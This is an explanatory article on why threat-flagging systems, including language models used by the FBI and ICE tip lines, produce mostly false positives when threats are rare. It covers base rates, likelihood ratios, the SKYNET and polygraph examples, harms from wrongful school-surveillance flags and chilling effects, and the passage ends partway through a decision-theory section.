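# False positives when language models flag threats for intelligence analysts

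## What does a language model do in threat triage?

Threat triage is the sorting of incoming tips, messages and recordings by urgency, so that staff review the most important items first. Police forces, intelligence agencies and technology companies do it because they receive far more material than their staff can read, and very little of it concerns a real attack. Many of them now give part of the sorting to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can summarise, translate, sort or answer questions about text. The model flags a message or person when it marks them as a possible threat that deserves attention. A false positive is a flag on something that is not a threat. Its consequences range from wasting two minutes of an analyst's time to sending armed police to someone's home.

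Companies and governments also use language models to screen private chats and intercepted calls. Public tip lines are a better first example because US law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use, and those inventories describe two tip lines in some detail.

### The FBI's tip line

The FBI takes tips from the public at its National Threat Operations Center in Clarksburg, West Virginia. The centre once handled about 3,100 a day, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. By September 2024 the average was 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, the bureau told The Washington Times (2024), and the centre had just had a record day of more than 7,000. The tips concern terrorism, theft, hacking, public corruption and any other possible federal crime. Threat intake examiners take them in shifts around the clock. The FBI's job notice, *Threat Intake Examiner*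 (2025), put the post at grades 6 to 8 of a fifteen-grade federal pay scale. An examiner's main decision is whether to refer a tip, which means passing it to a field office or another agency that can act on it.

Software now does a good deal of work before that decision. In *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents*, a Fox News opinion piece of May 2026, FBI director Kash Patel said that AI tools transcribe each phone call, draft a summary of the threat and compare it with other open complaints in the bureau's database. Every tip also receives a "lead value", a score that brings the most threatening calls to the examiners' attention. In Fox News' *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026), an interview from October, Patel added that leads then go out to field offices, and said that delivering the same information by telephone used to take three days.

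In its 2023 inventory, the Department of Justice listed the score as "Complaint Lead Value Probability" and dated its introduction to September 2019, earlier than Patel's account suggests. The software uses the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip to estimate the probability that the tip has lead value. Signs of lead value include a referral to a partner agency, a draft entry in Guardian (the FBI's system for tracking reported threats) and a threat to life. The department's Bureau of Justice Assistance defines a threat to life as "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person". That definition includes suicide threats, so a high-scoring tip may concern someone who is a danger only to themselves.

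The developers trained the score on past decisions by FBI reviewers, so it estimates what a reviewer would probably have done with a tip, not the chance that the threat is real. If reviewers used to refer too many tips of a certain kind, the score will tend to repeat that error. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, raised a version of this worry in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, saying that the tool might keep moving tips about certain types of people to the front of the line.

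The bureau uses the score differently depending on the material. For calls and electronic tips, the score sets the order of the queue, with the highest-priority tips going first to human review, according to another version of the Department of Justice inventory. Social media posts directed at the FBI are so numerous that only those scoring above a threshold go forward for review. Nobody at the tip line reviews the posts below it. An FBI official's statement, quoted by FedScoop, that a human continues to assess every tip can therefore be true of calls and electronic tips, but not of all social media posts.

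Officials have also described the model as a second reader. Cynthia Kaiser, then a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told a conference in June 2024 that the software reviewed the synopsis after a person had dealt with the tip, to check whether the person had missed something, MeriTalk reported. In that arrangement, the examiner forms a view first and the software can only prompt another look. In Patel's account, by contrast, the transcript, summary and score all exist before the examiner starts. An agency can use the same software either way, and its choice partly determines how useful the reviewer's judgement is as a check.

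The argument for using a machine is that people miss tips. In early 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz owned guns, was behaving erratically and might carry out a school shooting. The Associated Press (2018) reported that agents in Florida never received the tip, and that the FBI later admitted its staff should have treated it as a potential threat to life and sent it to a field office. Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland. Software misses tips as well. In a September 2019 email obtained by FedScoop, an FBI computer specialist discussed two tips that the new workflow would have closed, and warned a colleague not to "expect the algorithm will catch everything".

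Patel claims that the intake process helped the FBI stop an attacker who was plotting a mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool. On a podcast, he went further and credited AI triage with preventing a "school massacre", according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). Patel's article did not name the case. The case that fits is Zachary Newell's, whose arrest the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of North Carolina announced in *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (2025). Newell had posted on YouTube in late August 2025 that he would shoot 20 children at a preschool. Google reported the posts to the tip line on 31 August, and officers arrested him the next day. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison for communicating online threats, the same office reported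 in *Newport Man Sentenced to 2 Years for Threatening to “Shoot Up”* (2026).

Neither announcement mentions AI. The prosecutor credited the FBI with preventing a shooting, though the conviction was for the threats. The posts were about as explicit as a threat can be, and Google had already linked the account to an email address, phone numbers and a street address, according to Fox News. Any examiner who opened that report would have understood it. The software may have led an examiner to open it sooner, which would help on a day with thousands of tips, but the public record does not show whether it did. Patel has also not said how many harmless tips scored as high as this one.

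### The ICE tip line

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, has used a language model on its tip line since 2 May 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes the system, which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies. The system passes each web tip to a commercially available model that nobody trained further on the agency's data. The model writes a short summary, which the agency calls a BLUF (military shorthand for "bottom line up front"), and recommends a case category from a fixed list belonging to ICE's investigative branch.

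Analysts see the summary before they review the tip's details. The department says this saves time, and it expects the categories to help staff find and act on urgent cases sooner. The summary is in English, whatever language the tipster used. If the tip is in Spanish or Somali, the analyst can also click a button to translate the full account. The department classes the tool as "not high-impact", which affects the safeguards it needs.

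### How a language model differs from older tools

The simplest way to search text is by keyword. The Justice Department's Tax Division, for instance, has looked for confidential lawyer-client material with a tool that relies on keywords its operator enters. A keyword list for threats would flag any message containing "bomb" or "shoot", including film reviews and basketball chat, but would miss a man's message telling his colleagues to enjoy their last Friday. The one major advantage of keyword search is that anyone can see why it flagged a message.

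An older type of classifier needs past decisions to learn from. Its developers give it thousands of past items labeled with the right answer, it finds the patterns of wording that go with each answer, and it returns a number for each new item, usually without an explanation. The FBI's score, as the department described it in 2023, has this general form, although the inventory describes the technique only as "Natural Language Processing (NLP) models", which could mean almost anything that handles text.

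A language model considers the whole passage, so one sentence can change how it treats the next. It can treat "I'm going to kill him" differently when the previous message is about a brother who ate the leftovers. It also follows written criteria. A supervisor can ask it to treat any tip that gives a place and a date as urgent, and can reword the request the same afternoon without retraining the model. For this reason, ICE could start on a new task with a model that had not been trained on the agency's old tips.

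The model can also explain its answer in fluent prose, which gives a reviewer more to check than a score alone. If the explanation cites a weapon and the tip mentions none, the reviewer can easily see the error. But the model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, so it can defend a wrong flag just as confidently as a correct one. The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

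### Four jobs, and how each goes wrong

Language models used in threat triage classify, rank, summarise or translate material, and answer questions about a person. Many systems combine several of these tasks, and each task can produce false positives in its own way.

Classifying an item means putting it in a category, such as "threat to life" or one of ICE's case types. The most obvious error is to read a joke, a lyric or a quotation from the news as a statement of intent. A fixed list of categories stops the model from inventing its own, but if the list has no entry for "no offence described", the model will label a quarrel between neighbours as a crime.

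When a language model ranks tips by how threatening they look, one always comes first, even on a day when nobody has reported anything dangerous. Its rank means only that it looks more threatening than the other tips. A false positive arises when a reader treats a high rank as evidence that the tip is a threat, or when the agency sets a cutoff and treats every tip above it as suspect.

A summary or translation can make someone look like a threat even though it gives no verdict. A summary that shortens "my cousin heard he wants to hurt someone" to "subject wants to hurt someone" turns hearsay into an accusation. A translation can do the same to sarcasm or an idiom. Patel says the FBI's current translation models are roughly 80% accurate, so linguists can concentrate on the remaining 20%. He does not explain whether the figure counts words, sentences or documents. The plan also works only if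 the linguists know which 20% is wrong, and a fluent mistranslation looks just like a correct translation. Still, the volume of messages makes the pressure to rely on the models understandable. By Patel's figures, a single search warrant return can hold 180,000 messages and occupy six or seven analysts, working every day, for four or five weeks, which is roughly 700 to 1,100 messages per analyst per day.

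When a model answers questions about a person, its errors concern a named individual. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE's ELITE, another Palantir product, uses generative AI to pull information out of criminal records and warrants. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) drew on a leaked user guide to describe a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each and a confidence score for the address. The department says the outputs are limited to standardised address data. Even an address can be years out of date or belong to somebody else with the same name, in which case ICE visits the wrong household. The FBI's comparison of new tips with old complaints carries a similar risk, because a mistaken match makes one vague report look like two that support each other.

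All four jobs affect where analysts focus their attention. Tools that look like office software can determine "what gets read first and what gets read at all", according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

### The four outcomes of a flag

Whatever its task, a triage system either flags an item or does not, and the item either is a real threat or is not, so there are four possible outcomes.

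| | The item is a real threat | The item is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The model flags it** | True positive: a correct flag | False positive: a false alarm |
| **The model does not flag it** | False negative: a missed threat | True negative: a harmless item correctly left alone |

Three measures follow from the table. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags. Precision, which some sources call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. People often confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 1% means the model flags one harmless item in a hundred, but an analyst can't tell from that rate alone how many of the flags on the screen are wrong.

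If an agency lowers the threshold, the model flags more of the real threats but also more of the harmless items, so sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise. Raising the threshold lowers both. In the 2019 email, the FBI's staff weighed having fewer repeat reviews of "junk tips" against having the system wrongly close some tips.

The table is hard to fill in for a real tip line because somebody has to establish which items were real threats, and for most tips nobody does. Newell admitted writing the threats, but no court had to decide whether he would have carried them out. An agency that counts every referral as a success will record some false positives as true positives. Missed threats among the posts below the FBI's threshold go unnoticed unless an attack follows. The FBI may have better figures than the public does, but when FedScoop requested records on the tool, it received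 them with much of the text blacked out, including a section headed "scores".

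## Why are most flags wrong when threats are rare?

A good model can produce mostly false flags when threats are rare. The FBI's figures are not public, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a model screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Analysts have 10,089 flags to read, and 90 of them are correct. The precision is about 0.9%, or about one real threat in every 112 flags.

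The model is of some use, since a message it flags is 89 times as likely to be a threat as a message picked at random. Most of its flags are still wrong because there are 9,999 harmless messages for every threat, so the 1% of harmless messages it flags far outnumber the 90% of threats it catches. Catching the ten missed threats would barely help, since precision would still be just under 1%. Overall accuracy is no guide to the model's usefulness, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of messages correctly, compared with 99% for this model.

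### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the precision for any base rate. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $q$ for the false positive rate. The chance that a random message is a threat and gets a flag is $\pi s$. The chance that it is harmless and gets a flag is $(1-\pi)q$. Dividing the chance of a correct flag by the chance of any flag gives the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)q} = \frac{0.00009}{0.00009 + 0.009999} \approx 0.009$$

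The same theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. Dividing the flagged threats by the flagged harmless messages gives

$$\frac{\pi s}{(1-\pi)q} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{q}$$

The odds of a real threat after a flag equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here the likelihood ratio is 90, so a flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the flag is as evidence, and the starting odds depend on what the agency chose to screen.

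A precision of 50% means even odds that a flagged message is a real threat, which would require a likelihood ratio of 9,999. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, the model could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless messages.

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9,999 | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

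People who forget the starting odds commit the base-rate fallacy, which is also common in medicine. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), on the statistics of suspected medical misconduct, gives the example of a disease test whose likelihood ratio is also 90. The disease is about ten times as common as the threats considered here, but someone who tests positive is still more than 11 times as likely to be well as ill.

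### The likelihood ratio wall

Many US courts use scoring tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turned the odds formula round to ask how strong such a tool would have to be. A precision of $\alpha$ is the same thing as odds of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ after a flag. Dividing by the odds before the flag gives the minimum likelihood ratio:

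$$LR \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The first row of the table applies this formula to the million messages. The other rows show the likelihood ratios that Pollanen calculated, rounded to whole numbers.

| Base rate | For 25% precision | For 50% | For 75% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,333 | 9,999 | 29,997 | 89,991 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 147 | 441 |
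| 3% | 11 | 32 | 97 | 291 |
| 5% | 6 | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

In most US jurisdictions, police rearrest 2 to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. Published studies suggest that the tools courts use to assess this risk have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At those base rates, a tool would need a ratio of 19 to 49 for half of its "high risk" labels to be correct. With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, about one "high risk" label in nine is correct.

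The formula is old, as Pollanen acknowledges, and it applies to any method, including human judgement. The "wall" is a claim about what current court tools can do with criminal records, and text can sometimes be much stronger evidence than those records. For example, a message that names a school, a date and a weapon may well be thousands of times more common among real threats than among harmless messages. But a triage system's likelihood ratio is an average over everything it flags, and most of those messages will be less specific.

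Developers often respond to an overconfident model by recalibrating it, which means adjusting its scores so that, for example, 20% of the messages with a score of 20% turn out to be threats. Pollanen proves that this cannot raise precision if the threshold moves with the scores. Let $S$ be the old score, $t$ the old threshold and $f$ any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order. Then $S \ge t$ exactly when $f(S) \ge f(t)$, so the model flags the same messages, and its sensitivity, false positive rate and precision do not change.

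Recalibrating the model's scores can change precision if the agency keeps the same threshold. Suppose only 1% of the messages that the model scores at 90% are threats, and recalibration lowers their score to 1%. A 50% threshold will now exclude them. The remaining flags may be more precise, but the agency will miss any threats among the excluded messages, and it could have had the same result by raising the old threshold. Recalibration is still worth doing because it gives analysts a more accurate estimate of how likely a message is to be a threat.

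Pollanen also warns about the AUC (area under the curve), a popular measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, and it does not change when threats become rarer. By Pollanen's rough estimates, 70% of the flags from a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could be correct when half of all cases are positive, but only 10% when 3% are. A buyer who knows only the AUC therefore knows very little about how many flags will be wrong.

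### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Raising the threshold removes false positives but also misses more real threats. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined this tradeoff in the lie detector tests that the US Department of Energy gave its laboratory staff. The council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. The first four rows below are the council's numbers, and the last two follow from them.

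| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |

The stricter threshold makes precision ten times better, but 39 of the 41 people who fail are still loyal. It also classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, even though eight of the ten spies pass. The council called this an "unacceptable choice" and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the department to rely on when screening employees. Real spies might pass even more often, since they have a strong reason to learn how to beat the test.

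### SKYNET

The best-known public argument about these numbers concerns SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that used phone records rather than language. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides from June 2012, which describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. The analysts had seven known couriers' phones. They hid one at a time, trained a classifier on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one.

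When the threshold was set so that the classifier missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. That would be about 99,000 out of 55 million, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The slides also report a later version, in which analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and the false positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones. The figure of 15,000 that has also circulated comes from applying the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones the NSA scanned.

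A sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.008% give a likelihood ratio of 6,250, about 70 times that of the model in the running example. Even so, most of the flags were probably wrong. The slides do not give the number of couriers. If there were 100, the classifier would have flagged 50 of their phones and 4,400 others, a precision of about 1%. Half the flags would have been right only if there were 8,800 al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan.

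These rates are also unreliable because the NSA estimated sensitivity from seven phones. Patrick Ball, the research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The NSA's analysts called their results preliminary. They were encouraged mainly because 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one. This is some evidence that the ranking worked, although a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier.

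Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the top score went to one that the NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and that the NSA's slide labelled him a member of the group. Whether this was a false positive depends on what the flag was meant to identify. The classifier looked for people who moved around like couriers, as a reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders does, but it could not detect why he travelled. His travel was poor evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda, because it fitted his job just as well.

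The slides do not show that SKYNET chose people for drone strikes, although some coverage suggested it did. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it more likely that analysts used such tools as one source among several, in which case what matters is how much weight they gave a flag.

### The argument over data mining

Computer security researchers met the same problem earlier, in software that watches a network for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small installation where attacks affect 20 of the million records logged each day, or 2 in 100,000. If the software detects every attack and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson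 expects that people would by then ignore the alarms.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would log more records without a proportional increase in attacks. Similarly, when an agency collects more messages, the base rate of threats falls, and precision falls with it, unless threats are as common in the new messages as in the old ones.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government became interested in data mining, which meant searching large databases for patterns that might predict who would attack next. Schneier (2005) argued in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, published in Wired, that this could not work even on "the most wildly optimistic projections". Jonas and Harper (2006) made the fullest case in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. They wrote that a system with 99% accuracy would flag about 3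 million Americans as potential terrorists, and that following those leads would leave investigators less time for real ones.

Jonas and Harper also objected that there were too few similar attacks to train software on. Banks can use thousands of frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ from one another. Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. The government already knew about two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and several of the others shared addresses, phone numbers or a credit card.

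In one of their examples, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched its records shortly after the attacks for people who fitted his idea of a terrorist, relying heavily on ethnicity and religion. His final list had 1,200 names. Five were hijackers, and more than 99% of the people listed were innocent, even though the search's likelihood ratio was about 66,000 if it covered the whole US population. Asher also had the advantage of knowing what the attackers had just done.

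Taipale, who ran a policy research centre, answered Jonas and Harper before the Senate Judiciary Committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false positives when it looks for something extremely rare. But he thought the critics had described a system nobody would build, in which one classifier screens everybody once and every person it flags suffers for it. He said a real system would start with a higher-risk group, rank people instead of sorting them into two groups, and use several stages. It could also learn from much more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft and weapons purchases.

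This last point is stronger now than it was in 2007. A language model can work from written criteria, so an agency can now build a screening tool despite the shortage of past attacks, but that shortage still makes the tool hard to test. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, told the Defense Department that nobody can check a predictive model against rare events that have never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". An agency can count how many harmless messages its model flags, but it will have too few real plots to measure the model's sensitivity with any confidence.

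### When a low base rate matters less

Starting with a higher-risk group raises the base rate. Suppose the agency screens only 10,000 of the million messages, all from accounts named in earlier reports, and that 50 of the 100 threats are among them. At the same error rates, the model produces 45 true flags and about 100 false ones, a precision of 31%. Jonas and Harper thought the results would be useless unless investigators could narrow the search to data already known to contain a lot of terrorist information. Tip lines have a similar advantage over screening private chats, because somebody has already found each tip worrying enough to report.

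Narrowing the search has two drawbacks. The agency no longer looks at the other 50 threats, so it has fewer false positives but more missed attacks. The false positive rate may also rise above 1%. If the agency picks out messages that mention weapons, many of the harmless ones will resemble threats, and a model that reacts to the same words will flag a larger share of them. At a false positive rate of 10%, precision in the smaller group falls to about 4%. Narrowing works best when the agency chooses the group based on evidence that the model does not use.

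Ranking helps analysts who cannot read everything decide what to read first. A random 500 of the million messages would probably contain no threats. A random 500 of the model's flags would contain four or five, and the 500 highest-scoring flags should contain more. The two sides disagreed less about this than they seemed to. Taipale noted that Jonas had written, months before the paper with Harper, that data mining could be "quite useful for triaging" a long list of people the government already had some reason to look at, such as visitors with expired visas.

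The benefit is safest when the score decides only the reading order and staff eventually read everything, as the FBI says they do with calls and electronic tips. A threat with a low score has to wait, which can be serious, but someone will see it. If an agency stops reading at a certain score, as the FBI does with social media posts, the ranking becomes a flag with a threshold, and the arithmetic above applies.

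The remaining reply, that a flag only starts an inquiry, is a good one if the inquiry imposes little burden and can clear people. At two minutes each, analysts could read all 10,089 flags in about 336 hours, which is less than four hours for each real threat they find. Many agencies would consider that worthwhile. If every flag led to a police visit instead, officers would visit 111 harmless people for each real threat. That can be indefensible even if the same precision is acceptable for deciding what to read.

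An agency can respond to some alarms differently from others. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for network security, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Further evidence from later messages or a second screening stage can considerably raise the odds that a flag is correct, provided that it does not repeat the mistake behind the first flag.

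That evidence has to exist, though. Doctors can screen for a fairly rare disease with an imperfect test because they often have a better one for patients who test positive. The National Research Council found no such test to follow the polygraph. It advised that if the Department of Energy used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, and never by itself to action against an employee. In the council's example, that would mean 1,606 investigations to find eight spies.

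## What does a false positive cost, and who bears it?

A false positive does little harm if an analyst dismisses it, but a great deal if the police act on it. The agency loses the time spent reading it, and the person flagged may be visited, interviewed or arrested. If analysts reach a real threat late because they were reviewing false ones, its victims are harmed too. Even people the model never flags may avoid certain subjects if they know that somebody is screening their messages.

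### Analyst time and delayed threats

Reading the 10,089 flags in the running example takes about 841 hours at five minutes each, and only seven and a half of those hours are spent on the 90 real threats. If the million messages are one day's traffic, the agency needs 105 analysts working eight-hour days to keep up. Twenty analysts would have about 57 seconds for each flag.

An analyst can recognise a film review in 57 seconds, but that isn't enough time to read the conversation around an ambiguous message, look up earlier reports about the sender and check the translation. If rushing makes analysts dismiss one in five of the flagged threats, they miss 18 on top of the ten that the model missed. If they spent five minutes on each flag instead, they would read 1,920 a day. In random order, those would include about 17 of the 90 threats. The other 73 would wait, and another 10,089 flags would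 arrive the next day. Reading the highest-scoring flags first helps only if real threats tend to score higher than the harmless messages the model flagged.

A false positive can cause a false negative, although this is hard to prove in a particular case. An inquiry after an attack can establish that staff mishandled a warning, as the FBI admitted about the Parkland tip, but rarely that they would have handled it properly if there had been fewer false alarms.

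Computer security teams work through similar queues. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a poll by Filigran, a security software company, that asked 168 cybersecurity leaders what wasted most of their teams' time. The most common answer, at 26%, was chasing false positives and low-priority alerts. The poll recorded the leaders' opinions and did not measure hours, and Filigran has a commercial interest in the problem.

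Gaggle, a program that scans what students write on school accounts, alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. This is much better precision than in the running example, partly because Gaggle also looks for signs of self-harm, which are far more common than plans for an attack. The district also received only about four alerts a day, few enough for somebody to look at each one properly.

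### Harm to the person flagged

Most people a model wrongly flags never find out. A stranger reads their message, closes the case and perhaps leaves a record of it. The harm grows quickly once the flag reaches someone who can detain them.

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that they would "kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents talk to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

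Her mother blamed the software for ignoring the context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused it, and that this should have been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But the school had little choice, because a law Tennessee passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The false flag might have led only to an awkward talk with a teacher, but the law made the consequences for the girl much more severe.

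A health response to a misread message can also harm a child. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed urgent care. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging.

Withdrawing a flag does not always prevent the harm. In October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun. Staff recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Four students allege in a lawsuit that officers handcuffed and searched them. The system analysed images, but police can also act on a text flag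 sent to them after it has been withdrawn.

Other false positives do more lasting or more serious harm. If an agency wrongly puts a traveller on a watchlist, that person may be unable to fly for years, and a mistake in military targeting can kill people.

### Self-censorship

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear attention from the authorities. Much of the evidence comes from comparing what people did before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed PRISM, a programme that collected data from large internet companies.

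Alex Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, tracked US Google searches for 282 terms through 2013. They had raters judge whether each term would get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, a note published by Wittes (2014), Tucker explained that US searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%, though she had expected no effect. One report of the study claimed that Americans had given up forbidden words altogether. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistics blog StatsChat called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

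In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a larger effect, found in the readership of Wikipedia. Penney took 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average after June 2013 was about a fifth lower than before. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted the equation

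$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $D_t$ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, $P_t$ counts the months since, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_2$ then measures the immediate jump or drop, and $\beta_3$ measures the change in the monthly trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas for the main results, because two wars in Gaza had sent its readership far above normal.

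| Wikipedia articles | Change in June 2013 | Monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% fewer views | Growth turned into decline |
| The 30 of these that raters found most sensitive | 26% fewer | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% fewer, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% fewer | Continued growth |

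Views of the terrorism articles fell about ten percentage points more than views of Wikipedia as a whole. After a correction for the similarity between consecutive months' figures, views fell 25% for the sensitive articles and only 7% for the security ones.

These results have two weaknesses. The study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out in an otherwise admiring review. Wikipedia's continued growth doesn't resolve this problem, because Penney's figures for the whole site covered all platforms. The security articles are a better comparison, since a general move to phones should have reduced their desktop views too. Interest in terrorism also follows the news, so the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised the readership from which Penney measured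 the fall.

A different kind of study, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that the public hardly reacted. It tracked Americans' interest in privacy for 30 weeks, using data from Microsoft's search engine and other sources. In the week after the first reports, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born that July. Tor, a system that hides what people do online, gained at most 15,000 US users. Surveys also suggest that most people changed little. In a Pew Research Center survey, 18% of the American adults who knew about the surveillance said they had changed how they used email at least somewhat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds* (2015).

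These findings are compatible with Penney's, because avoiding reading about car bombs takes no effort, unlike installing Tor. The evidence supports a modest tendency to avoid sensitive subjects, but not a general decline in internet use.

In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa (2026) ran a randomised survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, reminding some of them about government surveillance and assuring others of their privacy. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, and the assurance made no difference. Nearly all of the effect came from people who followed international media. Kazakhstan is an authoritarian state, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a democracy. In the United States, the people who substantially changed their behaviour included journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims, according to the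 Brennan Center, and these groups have the most reason to expect to be misread.

All these studies measured reactions to surveillance in general, and none varied the number of false flags. Halving an agency's false positive rate may therefore do little to reduce self-censorship, since people rarely know the rate. The chilling effect comes mainly from the decision to screen at all, but a well-known false flag could make it worse. One Lawrence student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Students who hear that story may stop writing about depression where the software can scan it, which would also hide the students the school most wants to find.

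### When a flag justifies action

Decision theory offers a simple rule for weighing these costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged message is a real threat. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of acting on a harmless message and $C_{FN}$ for the cost of failing to act on a real threat. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)C_{FP}$, and the expected cost of not acting is $pC_{FN}$. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

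$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

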